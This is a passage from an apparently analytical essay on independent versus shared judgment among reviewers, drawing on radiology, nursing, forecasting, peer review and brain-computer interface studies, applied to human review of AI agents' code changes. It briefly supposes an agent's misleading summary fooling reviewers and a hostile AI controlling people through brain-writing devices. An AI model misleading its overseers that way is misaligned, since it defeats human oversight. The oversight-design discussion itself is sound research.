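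When a second reader copies a mistaken recall, the case never goes to the arbitrators, who might have spared a healthy woman further tests. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time when blinded to the first reader's decision and 74.7% when not. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, blinded or not.

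After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with blinded reading and 4.16% without it, a difference of two women per 1,000. With blinded reading, 22.1% of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% without it. Screening caught almost the same share of cancers either way (82.4% and 82.6%). Blinding in England was therefore associated with fewer false alarms, whereas in the Netherlands it led to more false alarms and fewer misses. The two countries' different rules for handling disagreement can explain this.

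The English comparison is weaker than its size suggests, because nobody assigned the method at random. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader was going to be blinded (5.09% versus 5.35%), even though they had no earlier verdict to copy in either case. Centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or different patients. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recalls within the six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

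Oddly, English second readers copied recalls but not passes, while the Dutch results suggest that readers there copied passes. The reason may be that a Dutch reader who contradicted a colleague's pass was sending the woman to hospital on that reader's judgment alone, while an English reader who did so was only asking for another opinion. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the security engineer will flag a doubtful change more readily when a lone flag leads to a second look than when it blocks the release.

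The Dutch researchers also estimated the effect of arbitration in their own programme by having a third radiologist judge the disagreements afterwards. With blinded reading, arbitration would have cut the share of women recalled from 3.4% to 2.2%, but also the share of cancers caught from 83.2% to 76.0%. The third radiologist would have dismissed many correct flags that only one reader had raised. A majority vote can similarly overrule the one reviewer who sees a fault.

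Even so, this arrangement led to fewer recalls than showing the second reader the first verdict without arbitration. Both methods caught 76.0% of cancers, but 2.2% of women were recalled under this arrangement, compared with 2.8% when the first verdict was visible. A team that wants fewer false alarms may therefore do better to keep its reviewers from seeing each other's verdicts and have someone examine their disagreements. However, the third radiologist was judging old cases, with no patient waiting for the answer, and arbitration takes another expert's time.

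### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

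This is strong evidence for AI-supported screening as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of independence. The AI system's score helped determine whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram, and radiologists could see the system's output while they read. The trial therefore changed the number of readers, the information they had and their exposure to another judgment at once. The improvement might have come from the AI system's accuracy, from radiologists focusing more on suspicious cases, or from the system and the radiologists making different mistakes. To separate these explanations, a trial would also need a group in which radiologists recorded their verdicts before seeing the AI system's.

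### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. At a children's hospital in Sydney, policy required the second nurse to check most medicines independently. The nurses were not to tell each other anything about the drug or dose beforehand, in case the information was wrong.

In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses there as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Later, a reviewer who didn't know which checks had taken place compared what the observers saw with the patients' medical records. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of them, or 1.0%. Another 92.5% got a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other at least part of what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

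Among these doses, the researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. The rates are high because they counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except in the timing of the dose. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and wards, they found no clear benefit from the double check, although the data were compatible with a moderate one. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital.

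The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to analyse whether they work. Two nurses took part in more than nine in ten checks, but a log of their names would not have distinguished the 36 independent checks from the thousands of primed ones. Records of the two-person check in the EU AI Act could have the same problem.

Priming can't be the only reason that the mandatory checks achieved so little. When a double check was optional, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and nearly all of these checks were also primed. Yet there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 per 100 without, a difference that remained after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check. A colleague may pay closer attention when a nurse asks for help because she is unsure than when she needs yet another routine signature. But nurses decided when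 to ask, so the checked doses may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers didn't measure.

Nurses give practical reasons for not checking independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to double-checking. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which describes work on children's wards, some nurses considered an independent check unnecessary for familiar medicines and patients. One said of a dose that hadn't changed, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Reviewers who see a coding agent make the same kind of routine edit every day may also come to consider independent checks unnecessary.

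Nearly half of the nurses surveyed in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a double check, and 28% agreed that the check is often a superficial routine. Only 7% thought there were too many checks.

### What happens when nurses really check separately

Evidence on independent checks was scarce for a long time. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers were better than one. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

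A randomised trial published in March 2026 compared single checks with independent double checks in a simulated ward. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to prepare sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair used single checks for some sets and independent double checks for others, in random order. Single checks detected 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks detected 77.7%.

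Pairs of nurses detected more errors than single nurses, but the gain was only about half of what the simplest theory predicts. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, their misses are unrelated, and a catch by either nurse counts, then both will miss only 11.4% of errors and the pair should detect 88.6%. The pairs presumably fell short because some errors were hard for everyone.

The benefit also depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience detected 82.5% of errors with independent double checks and 63.2% with single checks. Less experienced nurses detected 67.0% with double checks and 73.0% with single checks, a difference that could be due to chance. These less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they were the only checker than when they were the first of two. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means doing less when working with others than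 alone.

The nurses who checked first had no verdict to copy, so just knowing that somebody else would check apparently made them less careful. Hiding verdicts therefore prevents copying but not the diluted responsibility that Gaube and colleagues identified in their interview-scoring example. A developer who knows that the security engineer will review a change after her may read it less carefully, even if neither sees the other's verdict.

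Talking during a check can also suppress a correct suspicion. In an earlier simulation with emergency and intensive care nurses, 7 of the 21 pairs that double-checked noticed a planted error, compared with 2 pairs in the single-check group. But in some double-checking pairs, one nurse voiced a concern and the other wrongly reassured her.

### Forecasts that other people can see

On the website Estimize, anyone can forecast how much a company will earn per share in the current quarter. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied users of the site, about a third of whom were financial professionals. The rest included students and people in other industries. The site averages users' latest forecasts into a consensus, and the company announces the true figure a few weeks later.

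The site had logged whether each user opened the page with other people's forecasts before making their own. For the same announcement, forecasts from users who had looked were closer to the actual figure by about 0.7 cents a share. Yet when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts separately, the average from users who had not looked was more accurate for 59% of 2,127 announcements.

Both results can be true because, by the rule from the Zürich debate, the error of an average equals the average individual error minus diversity. Users who looked had the smaller average individual error for 54% of announcements, but their forecasts were less diverse for 59% of announcements, so fewer of their mistakes cancelled out.

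But people choose whether to look, and those who know little about a company may be more likely to. So in 2015 Estimize let Da and Huang run an experiment. Randomly selected users saw a page that hid other users' forecasts for randomly selected companies. The researchers matched each of these blind forecasts with one made within 24 hours of it by another user, who could see the full page. The two groups had similar past accuracy.

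As before, seeing other forecasts made individuals slightly more accurate, by about 0.2 cents a share, but made the average worse. The blind average was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a count at least that high would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

After making a blind forecast, users could see the other forecasts and revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two, with one tie. But the two averages differed by half a cent or less for 11 companies, and the largest difference, about three cents, favoured the revised forecasts. The pilot supports keeping the first forecasts, but it doesn't show that revising them does serious harm.

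After these results, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Before the experiments, its consensus was more accurate than Wall Street analysts' consensus 57% of the time. In the year after the change in November 2015, it was more accurate 64% of the time for the same 1,641 companies. Other things about the site may also have changed, though Da and Huang found a similar improvement when they compared averages based on similar numbers of forecasts. For averages of more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

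Da and Huang found that the users whose forecasts other people looked at most were no more accurate than anyone else. When these users forecast above or below the consensus, the final consensus tended to move in the same direction, so their mistakes could persist in the final figure. A company could likewise be wrong to assume that the reviewer whose comments everybody reads is its most reliable one.

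Estimize's users probably copied one another less than code reviewers would. The site gives points for beating the Wall Street forecast, and the rewards grow for bolder estimates that beat it. A reviewer who objects to a popular change usually gets no such reward. Estimize's users also gave too much weight to their own information on average, and this overconfidence can help the group, as it can in the models of information cascades.

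The website also succeeded where the Sydney hospital had failed, because its software kept people's first answers separate. The hospital's policy explained in detail how and why to check independently, but its nurses did so for 1% of doses. English screening software can replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". A determined second reader could still look it up in the paper notes, but Cooper and colleagues think this would be rare because readers have so little time. People in a busy workplace are more likely to check independently if that is the easier option.

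### Scientists who see one another's scores

Grant proposals have no known correct score, so experiments on scientific review measure how much reviewers influence one another, not whether that influence makes them more accurate. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 research proposals. After scoring the proposals alone, 247 of the reviewers saw scores that had supposedly come from other reviewers. The researchers had randomly set those scores above or below the reviewer's own, except at the ends of the scale, where only one direction was possible.

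The reviewers were shown artificial scores that they believed came from real colleagues who had read the proposal, and they changed their own scores 47% of the time. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, no reviewer in a control group made any change when given the chance to revise without seeing other scores. So experts are also open to the influence that psychologists have measured in students. Giving some weight to a colleague's opinion is reasonable, but these scores held no information about the proposals, so copying them could not have made the reviews more accurate.

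Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. English radiologists similarly copied recalls but not passes. If code reviewers behave this way, seeing each other's verdicts will turn approvals into flags more often than flags into approvals, which is safer for a team that fears misses. The Dutch results are a reason not to rely on this. In science, the asymmetry also has a drawback, because a risky proposal that divides reviewers will tend to lose to a safe one that they all find fairly good.

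Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than everyone else, even though the process was anonymous and online. As in the averaging model, people who rarely change their minds have more influence on the final scores. A team may therefore gain little from adding a reviewer for her different perspective if she is the most likely to change her score.

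In the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, grant reviewers' readiness to follow another reviewer did not differ significantly by whether that reviewer worked in the same discipline. Physicians also followed colleagues in a randomised experiment in an online community, where their ratings of drugs converged strongly on the reference ratings they were shown (Ibuka and Nakajima, 2026, *Physicians’ Responses to Other Physicians’ Online Drug Reviews*).

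### Whether the first speaker decides the outcome

People often suspect that whoever speaks first in a live discussion sets its direction. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers there first review each paper separately. They then read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper online. Afterwards, senior reviewers, called area chairs, and the conference's programme chairs decide whether to accept it.

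The trial used 1,544 papers on which the reviewers disagreed, most of them chosen because they looked borderline. For 755 papers, the organisers asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion and later asked the one with the lowest score to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. If they had invited only the most positive reviewer, any effect might have come from an extra supporter in the discussion and not from the order of speaking. The reviewers and area chairs didn't know they were in an experiment.

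The requests worked reasonably well. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the positive-opening group and 2.76 in the negative-opening group. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. This difference was not statistically significant, and herding, where reviewers follow the first speaker, would have given the first group the higher rate.

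The data make a large herding effect unlikely. A positive opening might have raised the acceptance rate by about one percentage point at most. Many reviewers ignored the request, so the requests changed who opened the discussion for somewhat under half of the papers. The effect on those papers could be about twice as large, which would still be small.

This result seems to conflict with earlier research in which the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than its members' initial opinions did. But the people in those groups had chosen when to speak. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that someone who volunteers to go first may be more assertive or energetic, and might have prevailed even by speaking later. Appointing a quieter colleague to open the meeting may not reduce the more assertive person's influence.

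The trial also tested a narrow kind of influence. Before anyone spoke, every reviewer had written down an opinion and had the chance to read everyone else's, so the opening comment could add little that the others didn't already know. The trial doesn't show how an engineer would react if she heard the first opinion of a code change before opening the file. Still, it is somewhat reassuring that speaking order may matter little after people have committed themselves in writing.

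### Why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy

The ICML reviewers influenced one another, although speaking first gave a reviewer no extra influence. In both groups of papers, the spread of the scores shrank by about a fifth while their average hardly changed. Forecasters, radiologists and grant reviewers also gave more similar verdicts when they saw their colleagues' opinions. This convergence is the most consistent finding across these fields. Its effect on accuracy varied with how the organisation combined the verdicts, and with whether researchers measured the accuracy of individuals or of the group.

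When an organisation can't observe the truth, it is risky to treat agreement between reviewers as a substitute. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care that patients had received. After discussing a case, the two members of a pair agreed with each other more, but they agreed no more than before with reviewers from other pairs. Each pair seems to have settled on its own answer, because if discussion had been leading people to the right one, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

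Research on grant panels has produced similar findings. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which analysed proposals to a European Union research programme, earlier studies had found that panel discussion reduces disagreement between individual reviewers without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes the funding decision for only 10% to 13% of proposals. Those changes may still be valuable, because a meeting might correct a serious misunderstanding in one proposal out of ten, but greater agreement among reviewers afterwards doesn't show that it did.

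Comparing groups that have had no contact with each other is a better test than counting votes within one group. A company could do this by occasionally giving the same change to two separate teams. The comparison still wouldn't measure accuracy, because the same thing could mislead both teams.

Agreement is especially uninformative when faults are rare. The two readers in the English data reached the same verdict on more than 96% of women, but two people who each recalled 5% of women at random would agree about 90% of the time. Two who recalled nobody would always agree and never find a cancer. An organisation would learn more by looking only at the cases that at least one person flagged.

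More agreement between reviewers can go with worse results. The Dutch radiologists disagreed on 57% of the women the programme recalled when reading was blinded, but on only 29% when the second reader could see the first verdict. Two years of follow-up showed that the readers who agreed more had also missed a larger share of the cancers. Without that follow-up, a manager would probably have concluded that visible verdicts made the readers more reliable.

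## Trials that link or pool people's brain signals

The closest connection in the opening table is a brain link, which requires a brain-to-brain interface. Researchers have also built collaborative brain-computer interfaces, which pool signals from several people into one decision without sending anything into their brains. A link gives reviewers a new way to influence one another, whereas pooling might let a team combine its members' judgments while they work separately.

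### The case for joining minds

Some writers hope that linked people could coordinate well enough to keep up with advanced AI. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* collects arguments for and against using brain interfaces to make AI safe. A commenter on the post asks why nobody suggests wiring human brains together "to enable more efficient coordination and learning", and expects that if humanity survives, it will be by getting better at acting as a hive mind. The commenter thinks linked people could become superintelligent together without anyone needing to build an artificial general intelligence first, and that this would be safe because people presumably have acceptable values on average.

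*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a 2024 post by tsvibt, gives a more detailed version. Tsvibt believes that people alive today can't work out how to build advanced AI safely. One of the post's proposals is to put many thousands of electrodes into two people's brains and connect them. Tsvibt argues that a person who could think with two brains would be much smarter, and that two connected people might get some of that benefit. The connection would be faster than speech and carry more information. It might also give access to things a person knows but can't put into words.

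A 2026 post, *telepathy is algorithmically easy*, extends the idea to groups of about ten. An AI model would first learn how each person's brain responds to known sights and sounds, and then learn to predict what the person is about to say or write. Two people would then share the model as a translator, talking aloud at first to check what had come across. The author estimates that, if the hardware existed, such a group would have about a 30% chance of carrying out a "pivotal act", an intervention decisive enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

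None of these writers describes a review team. Burns comes closer in his talk *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, which covers whether brain interfaces could help people supervise AI in real time and intervene faster, but he doesn't propose connecting the supervisors to each other. Still, a good link could help the three engineers combine what they knew. Each held one harmless-looking fact about the deleted permission check, and groups often fail to bring such facts together in conversation. A link might also let a reviewer who can say only that something looks odd pass on what she noticed.

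### Objections to the proposal

The hardware for linking brains is a long way off. According to tsvibt, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and they wouldn't reproduce the two-way signalling between natural neurons. tsvibt also doubts that linking two people would make them much better at solving philosophical problems. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *what does lesswrong ea think of human intelligence* guesses that a useful link would need about as much capacity as the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. By that estimate, Neuralink's implants have about 100,000 times too little capacity.

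Reading thoughts is also harder than some of the proposals assume. *Telepathy is algorithmically easy* cited a study that decoded speech with 68% accuracy. A commenter pointed out that the study's task was to identify which of ten short phrases a person had been told to say. The author acknowledged the misreading, but still expects far better results from equipment with about a million times the resolution of current systems.

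Even a working interface might not help people keep up with AI. niplav argues that brain interfaces mostly speed up what people can already do with a keyboard. If an interface made people twice as good at supervising an AI system, a system twice as capable would cancel the gain. Researchers who make AI more powerful could also use the same interface. Equipment that can write to the brain, unlike equipment that only reads from it, might give a hostile AI system a way to take control of the person.

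In the telepathy post's most optimistic scenario, two linked people are better described after a year as one entity than as two. Two independent reviewers who each miss one faulty change in five would both miss only 4% of them, so a merged pair would have to miss no more than 4% to do as well. That might be possible if merging the engineers' knowledge made hidden faults obvious, but there would no longer be a second person to catch ordinary slips. A shared translator would add a common cause of error, and since the translator would be an AI model, the team would depend on one AI system to communicate its judgments about another.

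*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) examines who would be responsible for what a linked group did. Most philosophical accounts of joint action require each member to know about the group and intend to act with it. Lyreskog and colleagues doubt that linked groups will always meet this requirement. They describe an experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues in which three monkeys together completed a task by moving a marker with their brain signals. Each monkey controlled only two of the marker's three directions of movement, so none could complete the task alone, and none knew that the others existed.

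A large network of people might similarly reach a decision that no participant recognises as their own. This would cause problems for a rule like the one in the EU AI Act, which requires two people to verify a match separately. If a linked pair confirmed a false match, it might be impossible to tell who made the mistake, or whether the two had made separate judgments at all.

John Danaher and Steve Petersen, as summarised by Lyreskog and colleagues, defend the "hivemind society" by arguing that sharing goals and experiences could make people closer, more effective and more impartial. Lyreskog and colleagues reply that it is unclear why a collective mind would be impartial. They want philosophers to develop better concepts of shared agency and responsibility before the technology matures, though they don't reject it. They are most concerned about networks that connect brains directly and in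 every direction, whereas most existing interfaces send signals from one or a few people to one or a few others.

### The first linked brains

Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues linked the brains of rats before anyone linked those of two people. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (2019), a review, describes how implanted electrodes recorded the brain activity of an "encoder" rat while it performed a task. Other electrodes stimulated the brain of a "decoder" rat based on those recordings, and the decoder learned to perform the same task. Its behaviour was evidence that information had passed between the animals. But a decoder that follows the encoder's signal will also follow a mistaken one, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

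The first link between two people had the same limitation. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) tested three pairs, with each pair's members in buildings about a mile apart. The sender watched a computer game in which either an enemy rocket or a friendly supply plane crossed the screen. He had no controls, so to fire at a rocket he imagined moving his right hand. Electrodes on his scalp picked up the change in his brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). A computer then triggered a magnetic pulse over the part of the receiver's brain that controls the hand. The receiver's hand jerked up and fell onto a touchpad, which fired the cannon.

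Letting a rocket through is like missing a fault, and shooting down a supply plane is like raising a false alarm.

| Pair | Rockets hit | Supply planes hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0% |

When the researchers turned the magnetic coil over so that the pulse couldn't move the hand, the pairs hit nothing. This showed that the link worked, but it was slow because safety pauses limited it to one signal every 20 seconds. The second pair did badly because its sender couldn't control his brain signal well enough, while all three receivers responded almost perfectly. But the receivers couldn't see the game. They sat facing a blank wall, listening to music or an audiobook. If a company connected two reviewers this way, only one of them would be judging the work.

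In a later trial, the receiver at least had to interpret the signal. In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015) had five pairs play a guessing game. One person thought of one of eight objects, and the receiver asked three yes-or-no questions to identify it. The first person answered by looking at one of two lights flickering at different rates, which let EEG detect the choice. A yes triggered a magnetic pulse over the receiver's visual cortex that produced a brief impression of light, while a no triggered a pulse too weak to produce one.

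The pairs identified the object in 72% of games, compared with 18% when the researchers secretly disabled the link and 12.5% expected from guessing. The people answering got about 93.5% of their answers into the system correctly, and the people asking read about 94% of the pulses correctly. A single answer therefore got through about 88% of the time, and all three would get through in about 68% of games, close to the observed 72%. Stocco and colleagues assume that the pairs would have solved every game by talking.

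Mashat, Li and Zhang (2017) added a return channel in *Human-to-human closed-loop control...*. The sender's intention moved the receiver's hand, and the receiver's muscle response then triggered a stimulator that moved the sender's hand. Six pairs responded with 85% accuracy when people controlled the loop. The sender could feel that the receiver's hand had moved, but could not tell from this whether the receiver agreed with the movement.

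### BrainNet

*BrainNet* (2019) came closer to a review team because two people advised a third, who could weigh their advice. Five groups of three each played 16 trials of a game like Tetris, in which a falling block must fit a gap at the bottom of the screen. Two members, the Senders, could see the whole screen. The third, the Receiver, could see the block but not the gap, and had to decide whether to rotate it. Each trial went as follows:

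1. Each Sender decided whether the block needed rotating and answered with brain signals, by looking at one of two flickering lights.
2. The equipment delivered two magnetic pulses to the Receiver's visual cortex, one for each Sender. An impression of light meant "rotate", and its absence meant "don't rotate".
3. The Receiver weighed the two answers and made a choice, also through EEG.
4. The Senders saw the block halfway down, in the position the Receiver had chosen, and each sent another yes-or-no signal.
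5. The Receiver could then correct the first choice.

The groups made the right final choice in 81.25% of trials, an average of 13 out of 16, compared with 8 expected by chance. The researchers also made one Sender in each group unreliable by falsifying that person's messages in 10 of the 16 trials. The Receivers learned to rely more on the other Sender.

We can roughly estimate how much this learning helped by assuming that every message the researchers didn't falsify was correct. The two Senders would then agree on the right answer in 6 trials and disagree in 10. A Receiver who tossed a coin after each disagreement would be right in 11 trials on average, and one who always followed the reliable Sender would be right in all 16. The actual Receivers averaged 13, although errors in the brain signals must also have caused some of their wrong answers. Their ability to learn whom to trust is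 encouraging for teams in which one reviewer is careless or has been misled. But reviewers usually need to find out who was right before they can learn this, and many faults in an AI system's work are never discovered.

In the first round of the game, neither Sender knew what the other had answered, so the Receiver got two independent judgments. Before the second round, both Senders saw the Receiver's choice, which partly reflected what the other Sender had sent, so their answers were no longer fully independent. A Sender could then correct a mistake, or be swayed by the choice and drop a correct answer. The Senders had little reason to be swayed, because they could see for themselves whether the block fitted. But a database engineer who is unsure about a change might well give way when she sees the team leaning towards approval.

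The study had no comparison group whose members voted separately or talked, so the 81.25% doesn't show that a brain link improves decisions. One Sender with an ordinary keyboard would probably have done better than all three people together. The Receiver also had the final say, so a Receiver who trusted the wrong Sender would have spoiled the result, much as a badly placed central person did in the networks described earlier.

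Scientific American's *Scientists Demonstrate Direct Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans* calls it disconcerting that this work blurs individual identity and autonomy. The worry applies more to the trial by Rao and colleagues, in which the pulse moved the receiver's hand whether or not he wanted it to, than to BrainNet, where the Receivers consciously saw a flash, knew what it meant and could ignore it.

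### Weighting votes by brain signals

Collaborative brain-computer interfaces record people's brain activity without altering it, and use the recordings to combine their answers. An early experiment by Eckstein and colleagues pooled the brain activity of up to 20 people as they distinguished pictures of faces from pictures of cars. The pooled signals of eight or more people were more accurate than one person's ordinary answer, but never more accurate than the same group's ordinary answers combined.

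Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, therefore kept people's answers and used the brain signals only to estimate how far to trust each one. Ten people, who had no contact with one another, saw two sets of three shapes, each for about a tenth of a second, and said whether the sets were identical. The researchers combined EEG patterns that tended to accompany wrong answers with response times, since people usually take longer when unsure. Giving more weight to the answers that seemed more trustworthy made groups significantly more accurate than majority voting did.

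In later work by the same laboratory, the computer estimates the probability that each answer is correct and uses it as that answer's weight. Suppose one reviewer flags a change and the computer gives her a 90% chance of being right, while two others approve it and get 60% each. The approvals total 1.2 against 0.9, so the change passes.

If the three reviewers make independent errors, this rule gives too little weight to the confident one. The best weight is the logarithm of the odds that a reviewer is right, which is 2.2 for someone with a 90% chance of being right and 0.4 for someone with a 60% chance. With these weights, the flag outweighs the two approvals and would outweigh as many as five. If the people approving have all read the same misleading summary, their approvals should count for even less, because they partly repeat one another. A brain signal of each person's confidence can't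 reveal that overlap.

### How much the weighting adds

*Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (2017) tested group decisions on more realistic images. Ten people working alone saw Arctic scenes full of penguins, each for a quarter of a second, and decided whether each scene also contained a polar bear. A quarter of the scenes did. The researchers then used a computer to form every possible group of two to ten from these people. Weighting votes by brain signals and response times clearly beat majority voting in groups of two, four, six and eight. Among odd-sized groups, it clearly beat majority voting only in groups of three, and the two methods did about equally well in groups of five, seven and nine.

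The pattern arises because even-sized groups can tie. If two people are each right 80% of the time and toss a coin when they disagree, the pair is also right 80% of the time. Likewise, four such people are only as accurate as three. The extra member of an even-sized group therefore adds no accuracy when coin tosses settle ties, and almost any information about who is more likely to be right will improve the vote. A one-flag team never ties, so it wouldn't gain from better tie-breaking. It might instead use such information to decide which lone flags to recheck first.

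*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (2021) found that weighted groups of two to ten were also more accurate than traditional groups on two realistic military tasks. Some versions combined the brain signals with how confident people said they were.

Solon, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Human Interest Detection in Complex and Dynamic Settings*, used no votes. Sixteen men watched a 15-minute video of a drive through a virtual city and looked for two kinds of target, armed men and tables that might hide explosives. A computer averaged their brain responses to work out when a target was on the screen. In clear conditions, it gave a randomly chosen moment with a target a higher score than one without 87% of the time. In fog, this fell to 77%. Accuracy rose with almost every added person,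 but the fifteenth and sixteenth made no significant difference. Even combining all sixteen men's responses didn't make up for the fog, which obscured everyone's view.

*Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 trial in which 23 people watched a landscape from a simulated drone and separated targets from other objects. They were right 93.8% of the time in bright light and 77.6% of the time in dim light. A computer used EEG from before each button press to predict whether the answer would be correct.

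The computer's predictions were weak for any one person. In dim light, it classed about 46% of wrong answers as wrong, but it also classed about 35% of right answers as wrong. An answer it classed as wrong therefore had about a 28% chance of being wrong, compared with about 22% for all answers.

Weak evidence from many people can still be useful. Baker and colleagues combined the individual recordings into simulated teams of 2 to 16 people. In the largest teams, simple majority voting already worked so well that weighting the votes could matter only when the vote was tied or within one vote of a tie. On these close votes in dim light, teams that used the brain signal were right 57% of the time with two members and 88% with 16. The table compares three ways of deciding them.

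| How the simulated team weighted its votes | Dim light, 16 people | Bright light, 8 people |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | About 50% right | About 50% right |
| By brain signal | 88.2% | About 10% |
| By stated confidence | 99.4% | 94.3% |

In bright light, people made too few mistakes for the computer to learn to recognise them. It identified only 12% of wrong answers, and using it to settle close votes was far worse than tossing a coin. A system for reviewing AI output could also have too few examples to learn from if reviewers seldom make errors, or if nobody discovers the errors they make.

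In the 2026 trial, weighting people's answers by their stated confidence worked better than weighting them by brain signals. In the polar bear experiments, brain signals and response times had provided better weights than stated confidence. The tasks and methods differed, so it remains unclear which is generally better. Response times were unreliable in the 2026 trial. Faster answers were more accurate overall, but on close votes the correct answers were slower, so relying on the fastest people led teams to wrong answers.

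Baker and colleagues think the brain signal is useful mainly because it is available before a person has answered. That could matter to someone who has seconds to stop a vehicle or a weapon, but a reviewer with an afternoon to read a code change can just as well rate their confidence at the end. None of these systems would help much with an error that everyone confidently misses, because a reviewer who believes the agent's summary presumably shows little sign of doubt in their brain activity.

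### Brains that respond in step

Some researchers record the brain activity of several team members at once and measure synchrony, the extent to which that activity rises and falls together. Teams with more synchrony may also perform better, but that would not show that synchrony improves performance. Skilled or motivated people may all pay close attention to the task, which would make their brains respond alike and also help them succeed. Good conversation could also have both effects.

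People's brains can respond in step without any contact between them. In the video experiment by Solon and colleagues, viewers' responses tended to rise around the same moments because they all saw the same targets. Three engineers reading the same file at the same time might show synchrony for the same reason. To show that synchrony itself matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping what people see, hear and say the same, for example by stimulating team members' brains in step for some teams and out of step for others.

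If synchrony does help teams, it most plausibly helps in work that needs timing, such as playing music. Looking for faults is different, because reviewers who attend to the same line at the same moment may all miss the same fault elsewhere. A manager who judged a review team by its synchrony could end up rewarding the overlap that extra reviewers are supposed to avoid.

### What contact did to people's confidence

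Only one of these trials compares people who worked apart with people who could influence one another. In the last polar bear experiment, the researchers paired people in separate rooms. After each picture, both gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw their partner's for two seconds, and answered again. Nothing passed directly between their brains, so the comparison covers only ordinary contact.

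Individuals in these pairs made almost 50% more errors than people who worked alone. Their stated confidence was also no longer related to whether they were right, so it was useless for weighting votes. Groups made the best decisions when their members had no contact and the computer weighted their votes using brain signals and response times.

The comparison is between ten people in one experiment and seven pairs in another, so differences between the participants may explain some of the result. Seeing a number for two seconds may also be a poor substitute for the free conversation that helped Bahrami's pairs. If the finding holds up, though, contact can make a team's confidence ratings less useful for deciding whom to believe, so a manager who wants those ratings should collect them before reviewers see one another's.

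Keeping people apart does not make their errors independent. If 16 people were each right 77.6% of the time and made independent errors, their majority verdict would be correct about 99% of the time. If each were right 93.8% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. The simulated teams of 16 in the virtual-reality trial reached 94% to 99% across the two conditions, so in at least one condition they did worse than they would have with independent errors. Some objects were probably hard for everyone. People found it harder to detect real targets than to dismiss other objects, and votes were closest on the real targets.

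The trials that linked brains can't provide a similar estimate. They measured whether a message got through and whether the group completed its task, and the receivers couldn't see enough to judge for themselves. Testing independence by counting joint misses of planted faults, as suggested earlier, would require both linked people to judge every item. The disabled links that Rao, Stocco and their colleagues used as controls would provide the comparison. If each person missed 20% of the faults in both conditions, but the pair jointly missed 4% with the link off and 10% with it on, the link would have more than doubled the faults that got past both people without changing either person's score.

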